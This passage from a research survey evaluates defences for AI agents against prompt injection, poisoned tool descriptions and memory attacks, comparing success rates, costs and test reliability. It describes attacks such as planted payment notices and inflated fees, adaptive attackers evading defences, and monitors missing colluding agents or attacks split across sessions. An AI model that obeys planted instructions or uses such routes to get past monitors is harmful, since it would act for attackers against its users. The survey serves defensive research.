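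Shi and colleagues poisoned about 40% of AgentDojo's tool descriptions, choosing tools that agents rarely used. With GPT-4o-mini, the defence cut the attack success rate from 10.3% to zero. An automated attacker with knowledge of the defence raised the rate to 15.5% without the defence and 2.1% (two of 97 tasks) with it.

In a further test with GPT-4o, the checks alone gave the same attack success rate as the full system, 2.1%, but the agent completed only 27% of tasks under attack, compared with 59% with the full system. The checks therefore block the attacks, and the separate lists help the agent complete its tasks despite them.

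Tool-Guard protects less if the attacker also controls what a tool returns. The check on details accepts any value that appeared in an earlier tool result, so an account number from the planted notice might pass. The other check would then have to detect that the user never asked for a new account.

### Testing what caused a tool call

AttriGuard tests whether outside text caused the agent to make a call. Each time the agent proposes a call, AttriGuard runs the same model again with the same request and past actions, but with a rewritten version of everything the tools returned. The rewrite keeps the facts but weakens wording that could direct the agent. It turns code-like structures into ordinary sentences, and changes "you should send the report" to a statement that the text says the report should be sent. A stricter setting also weakens claims that one action requires another.

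He and colleagues define the effect of the outside text on a call $c$ as

$$\text{CE}(c) = \log p(c) - \log p^{(0)}(c)$$

where $p(c)$ is the probability that the agent makes the call after reading the original text, and $p^{(0)}(c)$ is the probability when the text can inform the agent but not direct it. If the probability falls from 0.9 to 0.8, the effect is about 0.1. If it falls from 0.9 to 0.03, the effect is 3.4, which suggests that the text was giving orders.

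Most commercial models don't expose these probabilities, so AttriGuard checks whether the call appears again in the second run. A call passes if the tool and its inputs match. If only the tool matches, another model checks whether the call still fits the user's request. Otherwise AttriGuard blocks the call and prompts the agent to continue with the user's task. The agent always works from the original text. When He and colleagues had it work from the rewritten text instead, the share of tasks it completed when not under attack fell from 71% to 62%.

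AttriGuard was also tested against adaptive attackers, who had 200 attempts at each of 61 cases. With its stricter setting, it let through four attacks on Gemini 2.5 Flash and six on Llama 3.3 70B. MELON, another defence that runs the agent a second time, stopped every ordinary attack on the same Gemini cases, but 82% of the adaptive attacks succeeded.

### Results on AgentDojo

The table compares three of these defences against attacks planted in tool results. Each cell gives the figure without the defence, then with it. The GPT-4o-mini results come from Wen and colleagues, and the others come from He and colleagues, who averaged their results over four kinds of attack.

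| Defence and model | ASR | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentSys, GPT-4o-mini | 30.7 / 0.8% | 63.5 / 64.4% | 48.3 / 52.9% |
| CaMeL, GPT-4o-mini | 30.7 / 0.0% | 63.5 / 30.0% | 48.3 / 33.4% |
| CaMeL, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 16.9 / 0.0% | 57.6 / 38.0% | 42.7 / 42.5% |
| AttriGuard, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 16.9 / 0.0% | 57.6 / 67.4% | 42.7 / 52.3% |
| CaMeL, Llama 3.3 70B | 15.5 / 0.0% | 59.8 / 37.0% | 47.7 / 39.3% |
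| AttriGuard, Llama 3.3 70B | 15.5 / 0.0% | 59.8 / 54.4% | 47.7 / 48.0% |

CaMeL loses many more tasks than the other two when there is no attack. Under attack, the gap between CaMeL and an undefended agent narrows, and on Gemini it disappears, because attacks make the undefended agent fail some of its tasks. Adaptive attackers did get past AttriGuard, so its zeros don't mean that it is as secure as CaMeL. He et al. also removed 62 attacks that they considered outside AttriGuard's purpose, so the two studies' figures aren't directly comparable.

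All of these results come from a single agent serving one user. AgentSys probably carries over best to multi-agent systems, because its main agent and workers already resemble a coordinator with specialists. But its workers last for only one call, whereas a specialist that keeps a memory could store the planted text and return it later.

AttriGuard and Tool-Guard are harder to apply to multi-agent systems because both compare a call with the user's request, but a payment agent takes its instructions from the coordinator. If the coordinator orders a payment to the attacker's account, the payment agent's call matches its instructions and would probably pass. The operator would need to run the test on the coordinator, treating the web agent's report as outside text, or send the user's original request along the whole chain, and neither study tried either option.

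### Where these limits fail

Labels and permissions can lose their meaning when agents or software rewrite them. In an example from Zhou and Zhang, a user allows an agent to send one summary to Alice, but the system turns this into a credential that allows the agent to send any email to anyone. The mail service would then deliver the summary to Bob even though it checks the credential correctly. The same would happen in the subscription example if "up to $500 to the supplier's usual account" became "may make payments".

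Summaries by language models can also obscure where information came from. One sentence may combine a fact from a web page with an approval from a manager, and the next agent can't tell which part came from whom. Restricting a source to short answers doesn't solve this, because a web page that can only answer "yes" or "no" to whether a payment has approval could still trigger the payment. Zhou and Zhang suggest linking each claim in a summary to its original evidence and to a record of what that source may decide. Keeping those links intact when agents merge and reword several sources remains an open problem.

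Some systems, such as SafeFlow, use a language model to assign the labels. SafeFlow tracks these risk labels across tasks, messages, tool events and agents, so a mistake by the model spreads with the label.

Controls also work only on the channels they cover. Yang and colleagues note that Maris, which checks messages and tool calls between agents, depends on all the relevant traffic passing through its checkpoints. Two agents that can edit the same file could exchange instructions without sending a message, and shared memory needs its own access rules. A supplier's tool could also open a new channel by starting to forward data to another company. Its name and inputs may stay the same, and the existing permission will still let the agent use it. Muruaga's record of past actions covers only one session, so an attacker can get past it by splitting a banned combination of steps between two sessions.

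The hardest attacks to stop this way use false content that an agent has permission to act on. Suppose the attacker leaves the account details unchanged but raises the fee on the page from $45 to $480. The user asked the agents to pay the fee shown there, the payment goes to the right supplier, and the amount is under the limit. Every signature is valid, and a policy that accepts amounts from the web will allow the payment. AttriGuard's second run would probably produce the same call, because the rewritten page still gives the fee as $480. He et al. exclude cases in which the user lets outside content fully decide the action the attacker wants, such as a request to complete every item on a list that anyone can edit.

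An operator can reduce this risk with narrower permissions, for instance by allowing automatic payment only if the fee is within 10% of last year's. But someone has to know in advance what a normal fee is. Without such a rule, the $500 limit still caps the loss on each payment, but the company finds out about the overcharge only if somebody checks the invoice.

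## What the defences cost in computation and delay

Even a defence that lets every legitimate task through uses computation, which researchers usually count in tokens, and delays the agents' answers or actions. A defence that uses few tokens may still be slow.

### A simple cost account

The cost of a defence has four parts: one-off work such as scanning a model or training a detector, work on each task, work on each message, and reruns after an alarm. The average extra cost per task is

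$$C = \frac{F}{T} + W + mM + aR$$

where $F$ is the one-off work and $T$ the number of tasks it serves. $W$ is the fixed work per task, $m$ is the number of messages that the defence checks, and $M$ is the cost of checking one. The last term multiplies the average number of alarms per task, $a$, by the cost of a rerun, $R$.

Suppose preparing a detector takes 10 million tokens and the detector then serves 10,000 tasks, or 1,000 tokens per task. For each task, the defence also uses 1,000 tokens on a final check and 200 on each of 24 messages (eight agents over three rounds). One task in ten needs a rerun, which uses 20,000 tokens. The average total is $1{,}000 + 1{,}000 + 4{,}800 + 2{,}000 = 8{,}800$ tokens per task, more than half of it for checking messages. If half the tasks need a rerun, the total rises to 16,800 and reruns become the largest part.

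One-off work matters less the longer a system runs unchanged. For example, an operator has to repeat Microsoft's backdoor scan only when the model changes. ExpGuard needs heavier preparation because it learns from pairs of runs. Chen and colleagues got the best detection from three pairs, or six complete runs, for each training example, and a fourth and fifth pair did not help. Their figures for runtime overhead leave out this preparation. OpenEvoShield's training is ongoing because someone has to keep supplying new labels.

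Reruns are the hardest part to predict, because an attacker who can set off alarms can cause more of them, even if every attack fails. Several defences therefore limit reruns. Tool-Guard allows three attempts at the same call and plans twice and checks twice in each, so one action can take up to 12 model calls instead of one. AgentSys limits how often a worker may clean a tool's reply and start again, and ExpGuard limits how often it rewrites a memory.

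In a group of agents, the computation a rerun needs also depends on how far the attack has spread. PropGuard has every affected agent redo its later work, so a false tool reply that has reached five agents takes more computation to repair than one the system catches before delivery.

### How the cost grows with agents and rounds

If every agent checks every other, a group of $N$ agents needs $N(N-1)$ checks per round. Eight agents need 56, or 168 over three rounds. Twenty agents need 380 per round, and 50 need 2,450.

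A small classifier avoids most of this work. G-Safeguard's graph neural network scores all eight agents in one pass. It needs an embedding for each agent and for each of the 56 channels in a fully connected group of eight, but computing these embeddings takes far less work than 56 calls to a large language model.

Checking only the messages that agents send also reduces the number of checks in sparse networks. With one check per channel, eight agents need seven checks in a one-way chain and 14 in a star.

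Combining checks reduces the number of calls but not necessarily the number of tokens read. If each of the eight agents reviewed the other seven agents' messages in a single call, the group would make eight calls instead of 56. With 300 tokens per message, the agents would still read $56 \times 300 = 16{,}800$ tokens per round. A single reviewer would read only 2,400 tokens to check all eight messages, but the group would then depend on that reviewer's judgement.

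Longer conversations require even more computation if the reviewer rereads everything each round. It would read 2,400 tokens in the first round, 4,800 in the second and 7,200 in the third, or 14,400 in total. Over ten rounds it would read 132,000 tokens, compared with 24,000 if it read only the new messages.

### Why more computation need not mean more waiting

Suppose each check takes two seconds. Running 56 checks one after another takes 112 seconds, but running them all at once takes about two, with the same total computation. If the model provider allows only eight calls at a time, the checks take seven batches, or 14 seconds.

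A parallel batch also finishes only when its slowest check does. If each check independently has a 5% chance of being unusually slow, the chance that at least one of 56 is slow is $1 - 0.95^{56}$, or about 94%.

Some checks can't run in parallel because each depends on the one before. In a chain of eight agents with a check at every hand-off, the seven checks run one after another and take 14 seconds in total. The chain needs an eighth as many checks as the fully connected group, but completing them can take seven times as long.

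The next table applies the same distinction to some defences from earlier sections. The counts are the minimum each design requires, assuming a separate call for each judgement. The last column gives the minimum number of calls that must run one after another.

| Defence and case | Calls without it | Calls with it | Calls in sequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| RobustRAG (keywords), ten passages | 1 | 11 | 2 |
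| SMSR, five samples of memory | 1 | 10 | 2 |
| Cordon-MAS, one question | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| Tool-Guard, one action with no alarm | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| SAC, one round with seven agents | 7 | 49 | 2 |

RobustRAG makes almost three times as many calls as Cordon-MAS but could be faster, depending on the software, because it can process all ten passages in parallel. Shi and colleagues found that Tool-Guard multiplied running time by about 3.7, close to what would be expected from four calls made one after another. If the calls did run that way, running the two plans in parallel, then the two checks in parallel, might bring the multiple closer to two.

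Long outputs cause more delay than long inputs, because a model can process the tokens of a prompt in parallel but writes its output one token at a time. *When LLM Defenses Backfire* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 defences against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. Response time and energy use both rose with the number of output tokens. SmoothLLM, which runs the model repeatedly on altered versions of a prompt, raised both to more than five times their original level on Llama-3.1-8B. A perplexity check added very little to either, but it refused more than 40% of the ordinary requests in one dataset.

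Those tests used single models and no poisoned data, so the percentages may not apply to groups of agents. The link between long outputs and delay probably still holds, because agents generate text the same way.

An operator can also save time by choosing which actions must wait for a check. AgentSys checks a worker's tool call only if the call could change something, so reading a file or searching a database goes ahead immediately. Human approval is likely to cause the longest waits, since even a quick reply from a busy person may take minutes.

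### Measured costs

The table below lists published measurements. Figures with a plus sign are amounts the defence adds. In pairs separated by a slash, the first figure is the measurement without the defence and the second is with it. "None given" means the comparison includes no such figure.

| Defence | Extra language model calls | Tokens | Seconds per task | Model and workload |
|---|---|---|---|---|
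| G-Safeguard | None | +0% prompt, +0% completion | None given | Group discussion; agents' model and tasks not named |
| INFA-Guard | Rewrites for infected agents | +7.2% prompt, +9.3% completion | None given | Same as G-Safeguard |
| AgentXposed (Kick) | Questions to agents | +65.0% prompt, +206.6% completion | None given | Same as G-Safeguard |
| Inspector | Review of messages | +227.1% prompt, +74.9% completion | None given | Same as G-Safeguard |
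| PIGuard | None | +0 per task | +0.69 | Agents with memory; model and tasks not named |
| ExpGuard | Rewrites of risky memories | +1,598 per task | +9.69 | Same as PIGuard |
| A-MemGuard | Reasoning from each memory | +2,471 per task | +13.24 | Same as PIGuard |
| Claude Opus 5.5 as auditor | Review and rewriting | +4,067 per task | +24.34 | Same as PIGuard |
| MELON | Second run | 12,735 / 12,180 per task | 11.5 / 16.6 | Gemini 2.5 Flash; AgentDojo under attack |
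| AttriGuard | Rewriting and second run | 12,735 / 13,575 per task | 11.5 / 32.4 | Same as MELON |
| IPIGuard | Planning in advance | 12,735 / 56,000 per task | 11.5 / 102.9 | Same as MELON |
| CaMeL | Separate planning and reading | 12,735 / 149,299 per task | 11.5 / 165.5 | Same as MELON |
| Progent | Writing of permission rules | 0.84 / 3.07 million in total | 6.9 / 7.7 | GPT-4o-mini; AgentDojo, no attack |
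| Tool-Guard | At least three per action | 0.84 / 1.22 million in total | 6.9 / 25.2 | Same as Progent |
| DRIFT | Planning and checks on changes | 0.84 / 3.45 million in total | 6.9 / 52.1 | Same as Progent |
| AgentSys | Workers, checks and clean-ups | 0.82 / 3.25 million in total | None given | GPT-4o-mini; AgentDojo |
| CaMeL | Separate planning and reading | 0.82 / 6.09 million in total | None given | Same as AgentSys |

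The first four rows come from Zhou and colleagues, and the next four from Chen and colleagues. He and colleagues measured MELON, AttriGuard, IPIGuard and the first CaMeL row, while Shi and colleagues measured Progent, Tool-Guard and DRIFT. The last two rows come from Wen and colleagues.

Inspector is a separate agent that reviews and corrects the other agents' messages. Progent checks each tool call against a set of permissions, and DRIFT makes a plan and checks any departure from it. The times in seconds for Progent, Tool-Guard and DRIFT are simple averages over AgentDojo's four settings.

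### Why most of these figures can't be ranked

The token columns use different measures. Zhou and colleagues report the guard's tokens as a percentage of the agents' tokens, while Chen and colleagues report the extra tokens per task. AttriGuard's token figure, from He and colleagues, covers only the main agent. It excludes the model that rewrites outside text, although the time in seconds includes that model's work.

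A graph neural network or classifier also uses no language model tokens, but it still requires computation. PIGuard, for example, used no tokens but added 0.69 seconds of delay.

The same defence can also add very different amounts of computation on different models. CaMeL used about 12 times as many tokens as an undefended agent on Gemini 2.5 Flash, but four times as many on Llama 3.3 70B. Wen and colleagues' totals for GPT-4o-mini give a ratio of about seven.

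Token totals for the same defence can differ between studies even when the model and benchmark are the same. Shi and colleagues' total is 18% higher than Wen and colleagues' for Progent and 46% higher for DRIFT. Progent used fewer tokens than DRIFT in Shi and colleagues' test without an attack, but more in Wen and colleagues' test and when Shi and colleagues poisoned the tool descriptions.

Attacks can make a defence's overhead look smaller because they make undefended agents do extra work. On Gemini, AttriGuard appears to add only 7% to the main agent's tokens. According to He and colleagues, this is because the undefended agent had spent tokens on the attacker's tasks, which AttriGuard stopped early. On Llama, which was less vulnerable to this attack, AttriGuard doubled the tokens. An operator who expects few attacks should therefore base a budget on tests without attacks.

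The choice of tasks also matters. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested eight defences on tasks where the right action depends on what the agent finds along the way. Defences that control an agent's actions needed up to three times the baseline resources, far less than the 12-fold increase for CaMeL on Gemini. Some of these defences saved work by refusing early, which left the agent unable to do complex tasks. No defence in the study combined low latency with high usefulness and trustworthiness (which covered security and how well people could understand the defence's decisions).

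### Which kinds of defence are cheap

In comparisons on the same workload, small classifiers and simple rules fairly consistently add the least computation and delay, followed by defences that call a language model only after a warning. Having a language model review everything, or separating all planning from outside data, usually adds the most.

Among guards for group discussions, INFA-Guard uses much less computation than Inspector because it calls its language model only for infected agents. For every 1,000 prompt tokens that the agents process, INFA-Guard's language model processes 72 and Inspector's processes 2,271.

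The percentages don't translate directly into spending, because Zhou and colleagues used GPT-4o for the guard and other models for the agents. If the guard's model cost ten times as much per token as the agents' models, 7.2% more prompt tokens would mean 72% more spending on prompts.

A guard can also change how many tokens the agents themselves use. Under memory attacks, the agents used 35% fewer prompt tokens and 13% fewer completion tokens with INFA-Guard than with G-Safeguard. If the same overhead percentages apply to that test, total prompt tokens, including the guard's, were about 30% lower with INFA-Guard, even though G-Safeguard's detector uses no tokens. However, if each of the guard's tokens cost ten times as much as an agent's, the guard's prompt tokens would more than cancel that saving.

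The memory defences follow the same pattern. PIGuard added less than a second per task, but it stopped far fewer attacks that used forged memories. ExpGuard, which calls a language model only for flagged memories, added 27% less delay than A-MemGuard and used 35% fewer tokens. Compared with the auditor, it added 60% less delay and used 61% fewer tokens.

ExpGuard's times varied widely, with a standard deviation of 8.44 seconds, almost as large as the mean of 9.69. This is probably because some tasks need no rewriting while others go through several attempts. A-MemGuard was slower on average but more predictable, with a standard deviation of 3.83 seconds. For an operator with a strict time limit, the slowest tasks matter as well as the average.

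For attacks through tool results, an agent with AttriGuard took about three times as long as an undefended agent on both Gemini and Llama. With CaMeL, the agent took 14 times as long on Gemini and seven times as long on Llama. The average times on Llama were 105 seconds with CaMeL, 41 with AttriGuard and 14 without a defence.

If a provider charged $1 per million input tokens and $5 per million output tokens, He and colleagues' Gemini figures imply that 1,000 tasks would cost about $16 without a defence, $17 with AttriGuard, $105 with IPIGuard and $240 with CaMeL. The AttriGuard figure excludes the cost of its rewriting model, and would probably be higher without attacks.

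Some defences look cheap because the agent does less. PIGuard's average time on Gemini was 6.7 seconds, less than the 11.5 seconds without a defence. He and colleagues attribute this to shorter prompts, but the agent also completed only 11% of its tasks, compared with 33% without PIGuard. Dividing the average time by the share of tasks completed gives a fairer measure:

| Defence on Gemini 2.5 Flash | Seconds per task | Tasks completed | Seconds per completed task |
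|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.5 | 33.2% | 35 |
| PIGuard | 6.7 | 11.0% | 61 |
| AttriGuard | 32.4 | 52.8% | 61 |
| IPIGuard | 102.9 | 59.6% | 173 |
| CaMeL | 165.5 | 42.2% | 392 |

By this measure, PIGuard and AttriGuard took equally long under attack, although one had seemed almost five times as fast as the other.

Without an attack, Tool-Guard used 60% fewer tokens than Progent but took more than three times as long. Tool-Guard would therefore suit overnight work billed by the token, and Progent would suit tasks where a user is waiting for a reply. Tool filtering, which removes tools that look irrelevant to the task, used fewer tokens than no defence (0.49 million instead of 0.84 million) because the agent had fewer tool descriptions to read, but it still let many attacks through.

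The memory and tool defences ran on single agents, so operators of larger systems have to estimate the added computation and delay. If eight agents each used ExpGuard once, they would use about 12,800 extra tokens on average. The added delay would average about 78 seconds if the agents ran one after another. It would be much shorter if they ran in parallel, but usually longer than the 9.69-second average for a single agent, because the group would have to wait for the slowest one.

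## How reliable the reported results are

Developers of a defence usually choose the attacks, models and rival defences used to test it, so a good result may not hold elsewhere. In September 2026, Yang and colleagues published the broadest audit so far of how researchers run such tests. Of the 197 works they reviewed, 44 mainly evaluate the security of multi-agent systems, and only 16 of those test a defence. In 42 of the 44, the same agents take part throughout. The other two let agents create a few new agents, all run by one operator.

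Only six of the 44 works include a matched comparison with a single agent. Another 15 study harms that a lone agent could also suffer but don't make that comparison, so they can't show whether the group made the harm worse. Only 18 works report the exact number of agents, and 32 name the models they used. Thirteen calculate their own attack success rate (ASR), but they count different events under that name.

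*Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security* (2026) found a similar imbalance in a smaller set of studies. Ten of the 11 benchmarks it reviewed test single agents, and most experiments are short.

### What a fair comparison needs

Suppose a team claims that its guard stops a false tool reply from spreading among eight agents. The team needs five sets of runs on the same tasks to support that claim. The figures here are invented.

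| Agents | Attack | Guard | Harmful outcomes | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | Yes | No | 20% | 60% |
| Eight | Yes | No | 50% | 40% |
| Eight | Yes | Yes | 25% | 58% |
| Eight | No | No | 0% | 80% |
| Eight | No | Yes | 0% | 72% |

Interaction adds 30 percentage points of harm, and the guard removes 25 of them. If the lone agent had also failed 50% of the time, the guard might still be useful, but the team couldn't claim that it had stopped a problem caused by interaction. In the last two rows, the guard lowers task completion by eight points when nobody is attacking.

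Some harms, such as collusion, have no single-agent version. For these, Yang and colleagues recommend keeping the group and changing the relationship being studied, for example by removing a channel. Of the 36 works that study such effects, 12 do this. Yang and colleagues also recommend changing one factor at a time, keeping the definition of success fixed, and recording the models, the settings, the environment and the version of whatever judges the results.

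*ORBIT* (Hagag, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) presents a system for comparing defences and uses it to test four: warnings in the system prompt, a monitor that judges each action separately, a guardian agent that also remembers earlier actions, and a design that isolates the model reading untrusted content. On coding tasks, the monitor and the guardian cut a compromised agent's success rate by 60 points. Neither gave measurable protection against colluding agents, and none of the four defences worked against every threat tested. A large gain against one threat is therefore poor evidence of protection against another.

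Many tests are also too small to distinguish between similar defences. *ChannelGuard* (2026), for instance, used 30 questions from each of two datasets, with one random seed. If an attack succeeds on three of 30 questions, the measured rate is 10%, but the true rate could plausibly be from 2% to 27%. With 30 successes in 300, the range narrows to about 7% to 14%. Repeating runs can also change a count by about one in 30, because the models' outputs and the providers' safety filters vary.

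Automatic grading adds more noise. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026), a study of jailbreak defences, two sets of judgements by the same grader differed on 1% to 8% of identical responses. A defence's lead of two or three points over another may therefore be partly due to the grader's inconsistency.

### Fixed and adaptive attackers

Most evaluations assume a fixed attacker, according to *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*. A fixed attack gives a detector the same clues every time, but a real attacker who fails can change approach. *When Embedding-Based Defenses Fail* (Zhang, Zheng and Chen, 2026) argues that a low attack success rate against detectors that compare embeddings may only show that the test attackers were easy to recognise. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) found that stronger adaptive attacks bypass published defences against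 jailbreaks and prompt injection.

The table collects results for defences tested against both kinds of attacker. Lower attack success rates (ASRs) are better. The BlindGuard figures are averages over four topologies and measure how many agents gave wrong answers, while the other figures measure how many attacks succeeded.

| Defence | ASR, fixed attacks | ASR, adaptive attacks | What the adaptive attacker could do |
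|---|---|---|---|
| MELON | 0% | 82% | Make 200 attempts at each case |
| AttriGuard | 0% | 7% | Make 200 attempts at each case |
| AgentSys | 0.8% | 2.1% | Refine the attack after each failure |
| Tool-Guard | 0% | 2.1% | Search automatically, knowing the defence |
| BlindGuard | 25% | 23% | Use one attack rewritten to avoid detection |

MELON and AttriGuard looked equally good against fixed attacks and differed only in the adaptive test. But AttriGuard's developers ran that test, and they had more reason to find weaknesses in MELON than in their own method.

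BlindGuard is the only defence in the table designed for groups of agents, and its test was the mildest. Miao and colleagues wrote one modified attack instead of searching for the strongest one. The detector's AUC stayed at about 0.79, but the modified attack misled slightly fewer agents than the original had. They don't report how the modified attack performs without the defence, so it may have been a weaker attack.

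BlindGuard's collusion test doesn't show how the detector would do against collusion that makes an attack stronger, because collusion didn't make the attack stronger in the test. Without a defence, colluding attackers misled 28% to 36% of agents, depending on the topology, compared with 33% to 50% for attackers who didn't collude. BlindGuard lowered the figure for colluding attackers to between 17% and 19% in chains, stars and random graphs.

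A large number of attempts can also make a test seem more demanding than it was. AgentShield places fake tools in an agent's tool list and treats a call to one as a sign of compromise. Its developers ran 48 adaptive attacks on four models, three times in each of three languages, for a total of 1,728 runs. *AgentShield* (2026) reports that no attack evaded detection on the commercial models. However, GPT-5-mini refused every attack, and GPT-4o-mini was compromised in only 43 runs, all of which AgentShield detected. Even if those 43 runs were independent, seeing no evasions would be consistent with an evasion rate as high as 7%. They were probably not independent, since many were repeats or translations of the same attack.

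*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) reports a similar result more cautiously. Progent, the defence that checks tool calls against permissions, withstood one family of adaptive attacks on the small model Qwen2.5-7B. Average task completion fell from about 45% to 26%. The paper concludes only that Progent "held against this test", and notes that in one setting the attacks had failed even without a defence.

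Adaptive tests of single messages would still miss attacks that spread harm over several harmless-looking parts. Such attacks can escape guards that inspect messages one at a time. *GRAD* (2026) tries to address this problem by analysing whole sequences of actions.

### False alarms when attacks are rare

Suppose a guard has a true positive rate of 95% and a false positive rate of 2%, and one message in 1,000 is malicious. Of 100,000 messages, 100 are malicious and the guard catches 95. It also flags 2% of the 99,900 harmless messages, or 1,998, which is about 21 false alarms for each real detection.

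In general, if a share $\pi$ of messages is malicious, the number of false alarms per detection is

$$\frac{(1-\pi) \times \text{false positive rate}}{\pi \times \text{true positive rate}}$$

This problem is hard to see in benchmarks because they contain so many attacks. *CASPIAN* (2026) combined two multi-agent benchmarks into a test with 558 attack scenarios and 169 harmless ones, so 77% were attacks. The table shows how the same guard performs on different mixtures of attacks and harmless cases.

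| Share of items that are malicious | False alarms per detection | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 77% (the benchmark mixture) | 0.006 | 99% |
| 1 in 10 | 0.19 | 84% |
| 1 in 100 | 2.1 | 32% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 21 | 5% |

False alarms add up quickly in a group. If the guard's errors are independent, a task in which eight agents exchange 24 messages has a 38% chance of at least one false alarm, even without an attack. A guard that cuts off or replaces every flagged agent would therefore disrupt more than a third of ordinary tasks.

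If a second guard with the same error rates checked the flagged messages, about 90 detections and 40 false alarms would remain from the 100,000 messages. This again assumes that the guards' errors are independent, which is unlikely if both are built on similar models.

Raising a monitor's threshold reduces false alarms but lets more attacks through. When Hagag and colleagues set the threshold high enough to remove all false alarms on their tasks, the compromised agent's success rate rose from 12% to 30%.

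Researchers need many harmless examples to show that a guard rarely gives false alarms. If a guard flagged none of the 169 harmless scenarios in the combined benchmark, its true false positive rate could still be as high as 1.8%. In the one-in-1,000 example, false alarms would outnumber detections unless the rate was below 0.1%. Confirming a rate that low would take about 3,000 harmless messages with no false alarms.

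Test examples should include accidental faults. An agent working from an outdated file may send messages that look as odd as an attacker's. *CatchBench* (2026) notes that the original tests of G-Safeguard, GUARDIAN and SentinelAgent focused on malicious behaviour rather than accidental faults. A guard might be right to stop a faulty agent, but an operator who assumes the alarm means an attack would waste time looking for an attacker.

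Miao and colleagues tested BlindGuard without attackers, and the groups' accuracy stayed within two points of the undefended level. The undefended groups answered 90% to 100% of the questions correctly, so a majority vote would usually still be correct after the loss of a few honest agents. The result is only partly reassuring, because a group of specialists may not be able to absorb the same loss.

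A fixed score threshold, which doesn't require knowing the number of attackers, gave similar results to flagging the top three agents against prompt attacks in most topologies. Against memory attacks, the share of misled agents rose from 9% to 16% in stars and from 9% to 15% in random graphs, but hardly changed in chains and trees.

### Tests by other researchers

Developers of competing defences often rerun G-Safeguard, and their results vary. Against memory attacks, it reduced the attack success rate by about 60% in tests by PropGuard's developers but by only 22% in tests by Shi and colleagues, who developed SAIGuard. The two teams measured this rate differently, which may explain some of the gap. Developers also have less reason to tune a rival's method carefully than their own.

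*ACIArena* (An, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested G-Safeguard in three established frameworks whose agents cooperate on programming tasks. One agent was malicious. Each cell gives the result without a defence, then with G-Safeguard. The first three columns show the attack success rate (ASR) for different attack goals: making the system do something the user didn't ask for, making the work fail, and stealing data.

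| Framework | Unrequested actions | Failed work | Stolen data | Tasks solved, no attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoGen | 92.8 / 67.2% | 96.4 / 96.4% | 54.0 / 34.0% | 57.8 / 40.0% |
| AgentVerse | 50.3 / 33.1% | 60.4 / 74.7% | 61.6 / 56.2% | 60.0 / 46.7% |
| MetaGPT | 79.4 / 46.4% | 79.6 / 92.9% | 60.4 / 42.9% | 57.8 / 31.1% |

G-Safeguard gave partial protection against unrequested actions and data theft in all three frameworks. It did nothing to stop attacks on the assigned work in AutoGen and made them more successful in the other two frameworks. It also lowered the share of tasks solved when there was no attack by 13 to 27 percentage points. The margins of error for this drop are wide, especially for AgentVerse, but the share fell in every framework.

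An and colleagues' explanation is that G-Safeguard was designed for groups of near-identical agents that vote on an answer. In a programming team, the coder and the tester do different jobs, so cutting off either can ruin the final program. In a separate experiment, they kept the topology fixed and changed only the agents' roles, and the same attack went from almost always succeeding to largely failing.

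Other defences had similarly uneven results. Repeating the user's task after untrusted text cut the success rate of attacks on MetaGPT's work from 80% to zero, but raised that of data theft from 60% to 72%. An and colleagues' defence, which trims each agent's messages to what the task needs, cut data theft in AutoGen from 54% to 0.2%. But in AgentVerse, attacks on the work succeeded more often with it (74%) than without (60%).

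*Attacking and Defending Multi-Agent Collaborative Filtering Systems Through Connectivity* (Hu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested four defences in a film recommendation system, where 100 agents represented users and another 50 to 200 represented films. When a user agent considered a film, it and the film's agent both updated their memories, so false content could pass between them. A quarter of the user agents and a quarter of the film agents were compromised. The researchers varied how many films each user considered at a time and how many were in the catalogue, and counted how many of the remaining agents picked up the planted content.

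G-Safeguard reduced contamination among user agents in every setting. Among film agents, it made almost no difference when each user considered one film at a time or when the catalogue was largest. BlindGuard reduced contamination moderately among user agents in most settings, but had little effect among film agents except with the smallest catalogue. Hu and colleagues suggest that BlindGuard works less well for film agents because some of them have many more contacts than others. The agents in its original tests were much more alike.

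The other two defences were T-Guard, which restricts memory updates from agents that may have received tainted content, and M-Guard, which monitors important agents more closely and adds safety instructions to every agent. T-Guard slowed the spread of contamination and lowered its final level whether users considered one, two or three films at a time, and it helped most at three. M-Guard also reduced contamination, but its final effect didn't rise or fall consistently with the number of films considered.

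Some of the gains held, mainly for user agents and in well-connected settings. The study is both a reproduction and an adaptation, because the researchers rebuilt part of BlindGuard and left out T-Guard's image checks. They used one dataset and didn't measure whether the defences harmed the recommendations. They left tests with adaptive attackers and repeated runs with different random seeds to later work.

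One of their findings also casts doubt on short tests. Contamination rose quickly and then levelled off, but the settings where it spread fastest at first didn't always end up with the most. An experiment that stops after three rounds could therefore rank defences differently from one that runs until contamination levels off.

### How far the tests resemble real use

Pan and colleagues' tests of XG-Guard are typical of research on groups of agents. Most of the agents ran on GPT-4o-mini, a model from 2024, and most of the tasks were questions with a known answer. Such tests are cheap to run, easy to score, and anyone can reuse them, but they don't show how well the same defence would work with newer models on longer tasks.

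Changing the language model can greatly alter the results. When Miao and colleagues replaced GPT-4o-mini with the smaller Qwen3-8B in a random topology, the share of agents misled by prompt attacks rose from 42% to 75% without a defence and from 30% to 46% with BlindGuard. BlindGuard's AUC stayed about the same, so its ability to detect attackers carried over better than its ability to limit harm, which also depends on how easily the other agents are misled.

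Newer models are not reliably safer. Hu and colleagues found that newer models were harder to mislead in the film system. But in An and colleagues' tests, GPT-4o-mini resisted attacks better overall than the more capable GPT-4o, perhaps because a more capable agent also carries out harmful instructions more competently. An and colleagues couldn't afford to test models such as GPT-5. In their coding tests, Hagag and colleagues used a newer model, GPT-5.4, as the compromised agent and GPT-5 Nano as the monitor. This makes their results more relevant to current systems, although their attacks were fixed.

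Tests that use question-answering also miss harms that a majority vote can't undo, such as leaked data. Small groups of similar agents are also easier to guard, because the guard can compare several answers to the same question. In a company's system, only one agent may handle invoices, and the guard may have no similar agent to compare it with to judge whether its behaviour is normal.

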